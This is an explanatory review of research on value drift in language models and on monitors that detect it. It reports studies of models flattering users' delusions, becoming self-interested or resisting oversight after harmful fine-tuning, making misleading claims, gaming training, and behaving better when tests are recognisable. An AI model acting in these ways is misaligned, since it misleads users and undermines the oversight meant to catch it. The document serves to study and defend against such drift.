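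A model's dispositions depend on its concepts, but they can change while the concepts stay the same. Suppose a model used to refuse requests for people's home addresses, and an automatic scorer now records it as answering them. The model may no longer classify addresses as private, which would be a change of concept. It may still classify them as private but give privacy less weight, or it may have become more likely to answer requests of every kind. It may also still be refusing, but in a friendlier style that the scorer misclassifies as compliance. The studies in this area record behaviour or internal readings of traits, so a change of concept can only be inferred from their results.

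### Deployed models that change without notice

A company can replace the model behind a product without renaming the product. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk et al., 2026) compared conversations with ChatGPT-5 from mid-August and early October 2025. Both sets used OpenAI's API and the same model name, gpt-5-chat-latest, which OpenAI says points to whichever version ChatGPT currently uses.

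A second language model played a trusting user and began each 20-turn conversation with one of 14 messages about conspiracies, signs of mania or speculative theories. GPT-5 graded the replies for four good behaviours, such as pushing back or suggesting professional help, and four bad ones, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true. In August, bad behaviour outweighed good by about ten to one, but in October the ratio was roughly reversed, according to Kirgis and colleagues. Human graders also scored the October conversations and found that good behaviour outweighed bad by a smaller margin, about 2.6 to one.

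ChatGPT-4o behaved about the same on both dates, so a difference in the test procedure is a less likely explanation. The study used only 14 conversations per date and didn't repeat the test on the same day, so it can't show how much the scores vary by chance, though a reversal this large is unlikely to be noise. Outsiders also can't tell whether OpenAI changed the model's weights, its hidden instructions or a safety filter. In October, ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much bad behaviour through the API as in the chat interface that ordinary users see, so the results also depend on the access route.

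*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a much cheaper way to detect whether a served model has changed at all. The researchers sent the single letter "x" every hour to 189 API endpoints, the addresses at which providers serve models. They recorded the log probabilities of the most likely first words or word fragments in the reply, then compared each 24-hour window with the next. Over four months they found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with openly published weights. No provider confirmed any of the changes. In laboratory tests, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. But new hardware or software can also trigger a detection, so a detection doesn't show that the model's dispositions have changed.

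### A test with a known resolution

Language models' answers vary from one run to the next, and the models that score those answers make mistakes, so a reported rise in misaligned answers from 0.4% to 0.9% may be due to chance. Kaplan calculates that an 80% chance of detecting a real change of that size would require about 4,000 independent replies from each version of the model.

This single-author preprint from October 2026 therefore measures the precision of its method before it measures drift. Kaplan tested two open models: Qwen3.5-9B, which can write out its reasoning before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B, which has no such phase. To cause drift of known strength, Kaplan fine-tuned them on 6,000 medical questions and replaced a chosen share of the correct answers with subtly harmful ones, keeping the questions and the amount of training the same. Kaplan compared each resulting model with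 the version trained only on correct answers, because any fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour.

Each version then responded to three sets of prompts. The self-interest set has 30 questions about whether the model would take resources or access that its task doesn't need, and the oversight set has 30 about whether it would accept being stopped or modified. Each of these 60 questions comes in six wordings. The third set contains 35 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard benchmark. Another language model labels the replies, and the score is the percentage it labels as aligned.

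For the null test, every version answered every question twice. The true difference between the two samples is zero, so any measured difference is noise. On self-interest, the measured difference was typically about 3 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval excluded zero for 2 of 40 versions, the number expected by chance. This test is equivalent to checking a drift detector's false alarm rate on a stream that doesn't change.

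The smallest drift that the test would detect 80% of the time is 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% level, plus 0.84 for the 80% chance of detection). On self-interest, this was about 3 points for Qwen with reasoning, and 6.5 to 11 points for Qwen without reasoning and for Llama, whose answers varied more. For harmful requests, it was 11 to 23 points. Halving these figures would take four times as many questions. A better scorer would help little, because the scorer contributed at most 16% of the noise in the self-interest comparisons.

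### The shift that reasoning hid

The table shows results for different shares of harmful training data. The self-interest figures are changes in the percentage of aligned answers, relative to the version trained on correct advice. The internal reading is how far Qwen's activations moved in a direction associated with power-seeking, as a percentage of the movement at 100% harmful data.

| Harmful share of training data | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
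|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest, Qwen with reasoning | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Self-interest, Qwen without reasoning | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Self-interest, Llama | not tested | not tested | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |
| Harmful medical answers, Qwen with reasoning | 0% | 0% | 2% | 4% | 7% |
| Harmful medical answers, Qwen without reasoning | 8% | 25% | 42% | 51% | 54% |
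| Internal reading, Qwen | 20% | 49% | 71% | 94% | 100% |

With reasoning on, Qwen's answers showed no detectable shift until 90% of the training data was harmful. With reasoning off, answers from the same weights got steadily worse as the harmful share grew, although the change at 25% could be due to chance. Kaplan took the internal readings with reasoning off, and they rose similarly.

Part of the gap between the two settings comes from measuring it in percentage points, which compress differences near the top of the scale. The reference version was already 97% aligned with reasoning and 88% without it. Odds give a fairer comparison. At 100% harmful data, the odds of an answer that wasn't aligned rose about fivefold with reasoning and ninefold without it, a much smaller contrast than drops of 12 and 43 points. At 75%, the odds rose by a factor of only 1.4 with reasoning but more than 5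 without it, so at that level reasoning did hide most of the shift.

In a separate experiment at 75% harmful data, just 256 tokens of reasoning, or a few sentences, cut the self-interest shift from 21 points to 5. Replacing the reasoning with repeated dots or a repeated stock sentence also seemed to hide some of the shift, but less of it, and that result is uncertain. Reasoning may reduce the measured shift because the training examples contained none, so they mainly changed how the model answers directly. Or it may bring back the effects of the model's earlier safety training. Kaplan found little sign of bad intentions behind good answers. At 75% harmful data, only 6 of 349 replies combined misaligned reasoning with an aligned answer.

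An overall score would also have hidden the shift. In a preliminary run on seven dispositions, training on harmful data alone lowered the combined score by 2.6 points, within the noise, but lowered the self-interest score by about 18. Kaplan chose two of the final batteries because their scores had moved most in this run, and wrote new questions for them.

Kaplan names several limits. The study covers only two small models, three dispositions and deliberately induced drift. For most shares of harmful training data, there was only one training run, including at 90%, where the shift first appears with reasoning on. Those versions also ran on different servers from the reference version, and the unmodified model's score varied by up to 3 points between servers. When Qwen used up its space for reasoning without answering, Kaplan discarded the attempt and asked again, which probably hid some of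 the drift. The questions look like test questions, so a model that deliberately behaves well in tests could pass. To check the scorer, an AI assistant labelled all 60 replies in the main sample, but a person labelled only 20 of them.

### Reading traits from activations

Kaplan's internal readings use a method from *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026). Emergent misalignment is when training a model on a narrow kind of bad data, such as insecure code, makes it behave badly on unrelated questions.

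The method follows seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. For each trait, Nghiem and colleagues gave the original model five instructions that expressed it and five that contradicted it, and combined each instruction with 30 questions. If h⁺ and h⁻ are the average activations under the two sets of instructions, the trait's direction is

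d = (h⁺ − h⁻) / ‖h⁺ − h⁻‖.

The researchers saved the model at regular intervals during fine-tuning and ran 115 neutral prompts through each saved version. They measured how far the average activation had moved along each of seven directions since fine-tuning began. A random forest used these seven numbers to predict how often the model would give misaligned answers.

The random forest learned from runs on four datasets: insecure code, a mixture with some answered harmful requests, harmful medical advice and school mathematics. Nghiem and colleagues held out three others for testing: number sequences with negative associations, risky financial advice and subtly wrong professional advice. With four models and three runs per dataset, the test set contained 468 saved versions, 217 of which gave misaligned answers more than 6% of the time. The monitor missed 4 of these and wrongly flagged 5 of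 the other 251, with an AUC of 0.989.

The held-out data were more familiar to the monitor than this suggests. The number sequences didn't make the models misaligned, so every harmful run came from the two sets of bad advice, and the monitor had already learned from bad medical advice. For a further experiment, the researchers added a set of dangerous advice on extreme sports to the training pool. When they removed all the other harmful-advice datasets, the monitor missed 7.6% of the misaligned versions. When they removed the extreme sports advice too, it missed 68%. The random forest was the best of three prediction methods on the held-out data. Ridge regression, a linear method, missed 16.6% of the misaligned versions and wrongly flagged 21.1% of the others.

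The monitor rarely gave advance warning. Across the 24 harmful runs, it raised an alarm before the model's answers crossed the 6% line in 4, at the same saved version in 16, and afterward in 4. It is useful mainly because it takes fewer resources to run than repeated behavioural tests. It also has to be recalibrated for some new models. On a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the random forest missed every misaligned version until the researchers refitted it.

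Nghiem and colleagues also used the extreme sports data, training some models on dangerous answers and others on sensible answers to the same questions. In Llama, training on the sensible answers moved the activations 72% as far as training on the dangerous ones, but the pattern across the seven traits still distinguished the two. The monitor missed 6.2% of the misaligned versions and wrongly flagged 0.9% of the rest.

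A single trait reading is much harder to interpret. Kaplan found that correct medical advice alone shifted this reading in Qwen about twice as much as harmful answers added to the shift, but it didn't make the model's answers more self-interested. Nghiem and colleagues likewise treat the seven traits as joint coordinates, not as separate tests of the behaviours they are named after.

### Which stage of training moves a model's values?

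Developers usually train a chat model in two stages after its initial training on text. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference training, it learns from pairs of answers, one marked as better. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues tested Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models at intervals during both stages in *Value Drifts* (2025).

They asked 550 questions on 11 topics, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?", and collected five answers to each. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or was neutral towards the topic. For each stance s, the average of these probabilities over a topic's questions is the model's value on that topic, v(s). Drift magnitude is v(s) at the end of a training stage minus v(s) at its start. Drift time is the fraction of the stage's steps the model takes to come within the 95% confidence interval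 of its highest or lowest v(s).

Supervised fine-tuning changed the models' stances early in training, and the direction depended on the data. Training a Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, raised its probability of taking a neutral stance on immigration by 0.38, mostly in the first 9% of the steps. Training the same model on Alpaca, a set of artificial instructions and answers, barely changed that probability but raised the probability of a supportive stance by 0.15.

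Bhatia and colleagues conclude that preference training with standard data causes little or no further drift, but their own figures are less clear-cut. On one standard dataset, the preference algorithms SimPO and PPO raised support for climate action by 0.27 and 0.20 respectively. Both shifts are smaller than the largest shift on immigration from supervised training but larger than the rise in support from Alpaca.

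They attribute the generally smaller effect to the data, because the better and worse answers in a standard pair usually take similar stances. To test this, they built pairs whose answers took opposite stances. Training with a third algorithm, DPO, on pairs where the better answer favoured immigration raised support by 0.53. PPO left support almost unchanged on the same pairs, probably because it penalizes the model for moving away from its starting point. The effect of preference training therefore depends on both the algorithm and how much the paired answers differ in stance.

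### What could have changed?

These shifts don't have to involve a change in the model's concepts. In *Value Drifts*, for example, a model can support immigration more strongly without changing its idea of what immigration is. The neutral answers may not express a value. Bhatia and colleagues examined 500 neutral examples from WildChat and found that 62% were refusals and 38% were balanced discussions. A model that becomes more neutral after training on this data may have become less willing to answer.

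The ChatGPT-5 results have even more possible explanations. A model that suggests help more often may recognize delusions better, give the user's safety more weight, or have learned to suggest help to almost anyone. The comparison pools all 14 conversations, so it can't show whether the model also started to suggest help to users who didn't need it.

Trait directions come from inside the model, but they don't settle the question either. The monitor measures the average activation on neutral prompts, while a concept such as harm depends on how the model separates harmful cases from harmless ones. As with the photographs of cats and dogs, the average can move while the separation stays the same, and the separation could also disappear without moving the average. A probe with labelled examples of both kinds tests the separation more directly.

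Kaplan's design makes it possible to attribute the drift to the harmful content of the training data, because the reference version received the same amount of training on the same questions. It also helps to partly rule out a general change in willingness to answer. Without reasoning, training on correct advice alone lowered Qwen's refusal rate on harmful requests by 31 points, and comparing the harmful versions with the version trained on correct advice removes that effect. A change in style is harder to rule out, because a hedged answer to a self-interest question counts as not aligned, but a second scorer that rated answers from 1 to 7 found the same main shifts.

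Turning reasoning on and off gives the best evidence about whether the models' concepts changed. At 75% harmful data, Qwen gave harmful answers to 42% of medical questions without reasoning and to 2% with it. A model that could no longer tell harmful advice from safe advice would be unlikely to regain that ability by reasoning for a few sentences, so a change in how Qwen answers without reasoning is the more plausible explanation. At 100%, some of the self-interest shift remained even with reasoning. Kaplan didn't ask the models to judge whether a given option went beyond what a task needed, so a changed concept could still explain that shift.

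## Which techniques could monitor the concepts that an AI system's values depend on?

Suppose a bank instructs its chat assistant not to deceive customers. At first, the assistant's model counts a reply as deceptive if it leaves out a fee that would change the customer's decision. After several updates, the model counts a reply as deceptive only if it contains a false statement. Its concept of deception has narrowed, although the instruction is the same and the assistant still answers no when asked whether it deceives customers. Deception is a value-relevant concept, which means that a system must apply it correctly to act on its values.

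A monitor has to distinguish a change in a model's concept of honesty from a change in how much honesty influences what the model does. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) measured how often two Llama models made positive claims when the truth was negative or unknown. After training aimed at user satisfaction, the rate rose from 11.8% to 67.9% when the truth was negative, and from 20.9% to 84.5% when it was unknown. The models may still have been able to recognize such claims as deceptive. A researcher could test this by presenting the same situation in two forms, as a finished reply to judge and as a customer's question to answer. The concept has probably survived if the model still labels the misleading reply as deceptive but now writes such replies itself, and has probably changed if the model no longer labels the reply as deceptive.

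### What each family of methods offers

Few studies have directly tested monitors for value-relevant concepts, so most verdicts on them rest on evidence from related uses. In the table, "tested" means researchers have tried the method on language models as they change. "Plausible" means the reasoning is sound but direct evidence is missing, and "doubtful" means there is a known reason to expect the method to fail.

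| Family | What it needs | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Error-based detectors on an anchor set | Fixed cases with agreed labels | Tested, on other concepts |
| Adaptive windows | A continuing record of labelled answers | Plausible for dating a change, doubtful as the reference |
| Earlier versions as a comparison panel | Continued access to old versions | Tested with one old version, plausible with several |
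| Tests without labels | Activations or many outputs | Tested for showing that a model changed, doubtful for showing that a concept did |
| Localization | Enough cases of each kind | Plausible |
| Semantic-change measures | Text in which each version uses the word | Doubtful |

Error-based detection has the best evidence. Many companies use one language model, the judge, to score another model's outputs. If the scores fall, either the outputs have got worse or the judge has changed. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) separated the two with an anchor set of items that people had already rated. The current judge rescored one anchor for every five new items. The anchors and their human ratings never change, so if the gap between the judge's scores and the human ratings changes, the judge must have changed. This is a close parallel to the bank's model, which acts as a judge when it decides whether a reply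 is deceptive.

Li replaced the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Gemini 3.5 Flash a quarter of the way through streams of 1,200 items. The swap moved average scores by at most 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 200 anchors, a sequential betting test detected the swap in all 60 runs on one dataset and in 50 of 60 on another. With 50 anchors, rescored a quarter as often, it detected the swap in only 4 of 60 runs on each dataset. Two standard alternatives were also tested on the first dataset. A rolling significance test, repeated after every result, raised false alarms on 75% of the streams where nothing changed. A Page-Hinkley test raised false alarms on 8% of those streams and detected the swap in only 8% of runs, so its alarms were not evidence of a change.

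The human ratings in these experiments covered qualities such as helpfulness and correctness, which are easier to label than deception. People can label a written case if it states what the speaker knew. A model's own replies are harder to label because whether they are deceptive depends on what the model represents as true. Training a model to lie may not supply good examples either. According to *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), ordinary fine-tuning shapes a model's actions and not its beliefs, so it may produce a simple reflex rather than the more complex deception the monitor needs as examples.

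An adaptive window such as ADWIN could monitor the same record of right and wrong answers, but it would waste much of the information in an anchor set. ADWIN compares averages rather than repeated answers to the same cases, so it needs a much larger shift to raise an alarm than a case-by-case comparison does. After an alarm it drops older answers, so the new level of agreement becomes the baseline. The measured change also depends on where the window is divided, which is the window dilemma described by Gower-Winter and colleagues.

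Windows are more useful on live traffic, where cases don't repeat and the operator wants to know when a change began. *MOSS* (2026), a system for monitoring search and recommendation, compares each run with baselines from two windows of past runs. This is meant to catch silent changes in the judge and scores that decay very gradually. If both windows move forward, though, a slow enough decline will eventually become part of both baselines.

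Stream ensembles keep old models to vote on predictions. For values, it makes more sense to use old versions to find cases for human review, such as new messages that the current version and an approved earlier one classify differently as deceptive or not. This extends the monitor to cases nobody wrote in advance, and people need to label only those where the versions differ. *RADE* (2026) proposes a statistic of this kind, the probability that two consecutive versions choose different outcomes, such as answering or abstaining, for the same request. A difference may be an improvement, and the statistic misses changes in an answer's content if the type of outcome stays the same.

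Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, tested the comparison with a single old version. Both versions answer the same prompts, and a scoring function gives each reply a number between 0 and 1. A small neural network φ learns to bet on the difference between the old score b and the new score b′. Each pair multiplies the gambler's wealth by

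(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / exp(ε),

where ε is the amount of change that the operator will tolerate. As in other betting tests, the wealth at which the alarm sounds sets the limit on false alarms.

Richter and colleagues fine-tuned three open models to remove their safety training, then tested for a change in toxicity with ε set to zero. For Llama 3, the test detected even the versions closest to the original in almost 80% of runs of up to 2,000 replies, and false alarms stayed below 5%. But the test compares the two distributions of scores, not the answers to individual prompts. If a model stopped counting omissions as deceptive and started counting jokes, the distribution of its verdicts could stay the same. The monitor therefore also needs to compare verdicts case by case.

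A panel of old versions could help show when a disagreement began, but related versions share training data and probably many mistakes. If they all overlook the missing fee, they will agree. The versions also have to remain available. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) warns that a provider can replace or remove the model behind an unchanged name, so an outside auditor may lose access to the version that the original evidence describes.

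Tests that don't use labels can show that a model's outputs or activations have changed, but not whether the change is harmful. Nghiem and colleagues found that most of the variation in how fine-tuning moved their models' activations lay along a single axis. In Llama and Gemma, harmless training on school mathematics and harmful training on medical advice moved the activations in nearly the same direction. Two fine-tuned Llama models moved equally far along the axis, but one gave misaligned answers 4% of the time and the other 29%. Telling such cases apart required the full set of seven trait readings.

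A probe offers a more specific check. An operator could realign an old probe for deception to the updated model, as Duan did with four probes for other properties. If the probe still separates deceptive cases from honest ones while the model's own verdicts have changed, the model still represents the old distinction but no longer applies it in the same way. Duan also found that information available before an update helps predict which probes will deteriorate, so an operator could check those first.

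After an alarm, localization can show which kinds of case have changed. Suppose an anchor set has ten kinds of case with 50 examples each, and 5% of a model's answers differ from run to run by chance. If the model starts to misjudge 15 misleading omissions, about 17 of its 50 answers on omissions will differ from before, compared with two or three in each of the other kinds. If the 15 changes are spread evenly across all ten kinds, each will have about four differences, which is hard to distinguish from chance. Li found a similar advantage in monitoring topics separately. When output quality fell slightly on one topic, a test that pooled all topics never detected it, while a test for each topic often did.

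It is less promising to look for signals that predict which answers will get worse after an update. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) tested several such signals on programming problems. One of them, the change in the probability a model assigns to an answer, scored 0.80 for one pair of versions but only 0.52, close to guessing, for a different pair on other problems.

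Semantic-change measures could compare how successive versions of a model use the word "deceptive" in their explanations. Unlike a historian, an operator can have every version discuss the same incidents, which removes changes of topic. But the measures could miss a change if the model defines deception in the same words and applies the definition differently, and they could also pick up a change that is only in writing style. They might suggest new anchor cases, such as omissions that the model used to mention and now passes over. Asking the model directly about each case gives better evidence of how it classifies it.

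### A monitor with 500 cases

Suppose the bank has 500 anchor cases, each with an agreed label of "deceptive" or "not deceptive", and the approved version of its model agrees with 90% of the labels. Suppose also that 5% of that version's answers differ when it answers twice. This is realistic, since Kaplan cites tests of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that found rates of 2.8% and 7.0%.

The best comparison is paired, meaning that it checks whether the answer to each case has changed. With two possible answers, every change makes a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right. If the model hasn't changed, the standard error of the difference in agreement is √(0.05/500), or 1 percentage point. The smallest detectable shift, set at 2.8 standard errors as in Kaplan's study, is about 3 points. An unpaired comparison uses only the two totals. Its standard error is √(2 × 0.9 × 0.1/500), or 1.9 points, so the smallest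 shift it can detect is about 5 points.

The 3-point figure applies only to these 500 cases. To conclude that the model has changed on similar cases in general, the bank also has to allow for chance in its choice of cases, which raises the smallest detectable shift to nearly 4 points. Different wordings of one situation add less information than separate situations. In Kaplan's data, the correlation between wordings multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three. If the bank's 500 cases were 100 situations in five wordings each, the smallest detectable shift could rise from about 3 points to about 5.

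The monitor should also count changed answers, because gains and losses can cancel out. A bank of 500 cases is enough to detect a rise in the share of changed answers from 5% to about 8%, if the normal rate is known precisely.

False alarms become a problem when the bank monitors many concepts. Testing twenty concepts every week means 1,040 tests a year, and at the 5% level about 52 of them will raise a false alarm. Lowering the level to 0.25% reduces this to two or three a year but raises the smallest detectable shift from 2.8 to 3.9 points. A sequential betting test could instead limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm.

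All the tests of one concept also use the same reference. If that reference is a single run that happened to score well, false alarms may recur week after week. Averaging 20 runs of the approved version reduces this risk. It also lowers the standard error to about 0.7 points, so the smallest shift detectable at the 5% level falls to about 2 points.

### Why the reference has to stay fixed

Comparing each version with the previous one will usually miss slow erosion. If every update lowers agreement with the labels by one point, each comparison at the 0.25% significance level has only about a 2% chance of raising an alarm, and the chance that any of twenty comparisons does so is about one in three. After those twenty updates, agreement has fallen from 90% to 70%. If the bank instead compares every version with the one it originally approved, the gap reaches 4 points at the fourth update, and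 the chance of an alarm is about 84%.

A comparison panel has the same weakness if it contains only recent versions. A panel of the five latest versions averages 3 points above the new version, no matter how much all of them have already lost, so the panel always has to include the approved version.

For a fixed reference, the bank should store the labels, the exact prompts and settings, and the approved version's answers over many runs, in case the provider retires that version. In the *MOSS* experiments, changing the prompt or response format moved one judge's AUC by about 0.04. Kaplan's results show that turning reasoning on or off can also hide or reveal a shift, so the monitor needs a separate reference for each setting the bank uses.

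Testing only after announced updates isn't enough either, because a model's answers can change between them. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compared moral judgements that an Anthropic model made in June and August under an identifier the company documents as a fixed snapshot. By August, one component of the measured bias had halved, while a related one hadn't changed. The model also used its reasoning mode in every run, up from 59% in June. The paper attributes the difference to the system that serves the model, so the weights may have been the same throughout, but changed answers affect customers whatever the cause.

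### Detecting a change without adopting it

Stream learners adapt to new labels because the latest labels define the task. If a mailbox's owner now wants newsletters, the spam filter should let them through. But the latest labels for a value such as "do not deceive" may be wrong.

Suppose 50 of the bank's 500 anchor cases are misleading omissions, and hurried annotators relabel 40 of them as acceptable. If the model still classifies those 40 as deceptive, its agreement with the labels drops by 8 percentage points, and an error-based detector raises an alarm. The alarm is correct, because the labeling has changed. An adaptive learner would then train on the new labels until the model accepted the omissions too. Agreement would recover, the alarms would stop, and every measure based on the new labels would indicate a successful repair. A weighted ensemble could reach the same result without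 any training, by giving more weight to whichever version of the model accepted the most omissions.

Drift detection transfers to values better than automatic adaptation does. After an alarm, people can restore the model, correct the labels or accept the change, whereas automatic adaptation builds the change into the model before anyone has judged it. This is more dangerous if the labels come from the model itself or a closely related one, because the model is then trained toward its own narrowed concept.

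Some adaptation is still safe because it relies on labels that people approved before the change. An operator can realign a probe to an updated model and check the probe against those original labels. The operator can also retrain a drifted model on them.

### When the standard should change

A fixed standard will eventually be wrong because people's views change. For example, people may come to regard an unlabelled AI-generated photograph in an advertisement as deceptive, even if nobody minded when the anchor set was created. A model that learns this will disagree more with the old labels, and restoring the approved version would make the model worse. Shankar and colleagues found that people also revise their criteria when they see outputs they hadn't imagined. Li acknowledges that if the human standard moves, disagreement with the anchors becomes weaker evidence that the judge has drifted,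 until someone refreshes the anchors.

This is a good argument against treating the original labels as permanently correct, but they are still useful for comparison. The bank can score each version of the model against both the original labels and a current set. If agreement falls by 6 points on the original labels but stays the same on the current ones, the model has followed a change that people approved. If the current labels changed only after the model did, reviewers should ask whether they adjusted their standard to match the model's answers.

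A label should change only when someone makes a decision about that case and records the reason. In experiments by Levari and colleagues, people widened a category when clear examples became rare, so reviewers should see a steady mixture of clear and borderline cases. They should also judge some old cases without seeing the earlier labels, to check how consistent they are.

Somebody still has to decide which changes count as improvements. The updated model is poorly suited to this, because if its concept of deception has narrowed, it will tend to approve narrower labels. The developer understands the system best but benefits if it passes. The bank gains if customers overlook a fee, and the customers who would be misled may never learn that the definition changed. Richter and colleagues imagine a regulator that certifies one version and then tests whether the deployed model still behaves like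 it. The regulator is separate from the developer, but it must still choose which behaviour to score and the tolerance ε. A tolerance of 5 percentage points would let the bank's model misclassify 25 more of the 500 cases, and statistics can't determine whether that is acceptable.

At a minimum, the people who train the model shouldn't be able to change the anchor labels on their own. Where reasonable people disagree, the anchor set can record how they split. If 60% of a broad panel considers an omission deceptive, recording that figure is more informative than forcing a single label, and a later panel can show whether opinion has changed. Leaving out contested cases would make the labels cleaner but remove the cases near the boundary, where a small shift is likely to appear first.

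### What anchor cases can miss

Anchor cases cover only situations that somebody foresaw. If the bank's assistant starts to negotiate with other companies' assistants, 500 conversations with customers may not show whether it bluffs. *RADE* recommends testing each update on a fresh set of cases as well as a persistent one. The fresh cases have no existing labels or earlier answers, so the bank has to label them and run the approved version on them. They can show that the model fails in a new situation, but such a failure does not always mean that its concept has changed, because the approved version might have failed there too.

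A model may also pass an anchor case in its original wording and fail it in another. *The Wording Effect* (2026) tested for this by rephrasing benchmark questions and counting the answers that switched between right and wrong. The bank can keep one wording fixed for comparison and vary others to see how widely the result holds. The cases should also stay out of training data, since a model could memorize 500 answers without learning the concept.

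A model may also recognize that it is being tested and behave better than usual. Two judge models in Kaplan's study rated the questions 6 out of 7, on average, for how much they resembled a test. The questions that looked most like tests showed no less drift than the others. This is mildly reassuring, but the comparison covered only the 30 self-interest questions, and it would miss the effect if the model treated all of them as tests. Cases drawn from real conversations would be harder to recognize as tests, though the bank would need to remove customers' personal information.

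Another objection is that tests of outputs can miss a change in how an agent, a system that plans and takes actions, reaches its results. *Recursive Governance* (Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that keeps approving 73% of credit applications but for different reasons, which an attacker could exploit. The objection is sound when the monitor tracks the approval rate. A case-by-case comparison would detect the change if the agent approved different applicants, but not if it made the same decisions for new reasons. For example, the bank's assistant might go from disclosing every fee in the anchor set because hiding them would mislead the customer to disclosing them because they are on a compliance list. The difference would appear only with a fee that isn't on the list, so the anchor set needs cases in which the two reasons lead to different answers.

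Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj propose monitoring an agent's written reasoning. A separate model converts each piece into an embedding, and the average embedding of approved examples serves as a fixed reference, the "Golden Path". The monitor raises an alarm when the cosine distance between this reference and the average embedding of recent reasoning exceeds a threshold. In their test, the monitor flagged all seven agents with planted drift and none of the ten without it.

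That result is weak evidence for the method, because the test used 17 simulated agents and no language model. The agents' "reasoning" consisted of artificial vectors, and the planted drift was 3.3 to 8.3 times the alarm threshold. The test shows that the calculation can find a large shift in a set of vectors, but not whether an agent's written reasoning shifts in this way when its reasons change. Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj cite research showing that such text isn't always a faithful account of how a model reached its answer, and they describe drift in it only as a signal for review. The simulation also provides a useful warning about thresholds. A common way of setting them, which ignored the smaller size of the recent sample, flagged about 90% of unchanged agents in the highest-risk group.

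The Golden Path also stops being valid when the underlying model changes version. The proposal then requires the operator to suspend the agent, validate it again and build a new reference from the new model's reasoning. People must approve at least a tenth of the examples, but the calculation doesn't compare the new reasoning with the old. It therefore can't detect changes in the model's concepts from one version to the next, although they are most likely to change during an update.

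Work by MacDiarmid and colleagues, which Kaplan cites, better supports the underlying worry. Their model learned to cheat during training on coding tasks and became misaligned more broadly. Further safety training on chat-style prompts made it look aligned in chat tests, but it remained misaligned when it acted as an agent. An anchor set for an agent should therefore include whole tasks with known facts and simulated tools. The operator can then compare which records each version opens, what it tells the customer and what it leaves out.
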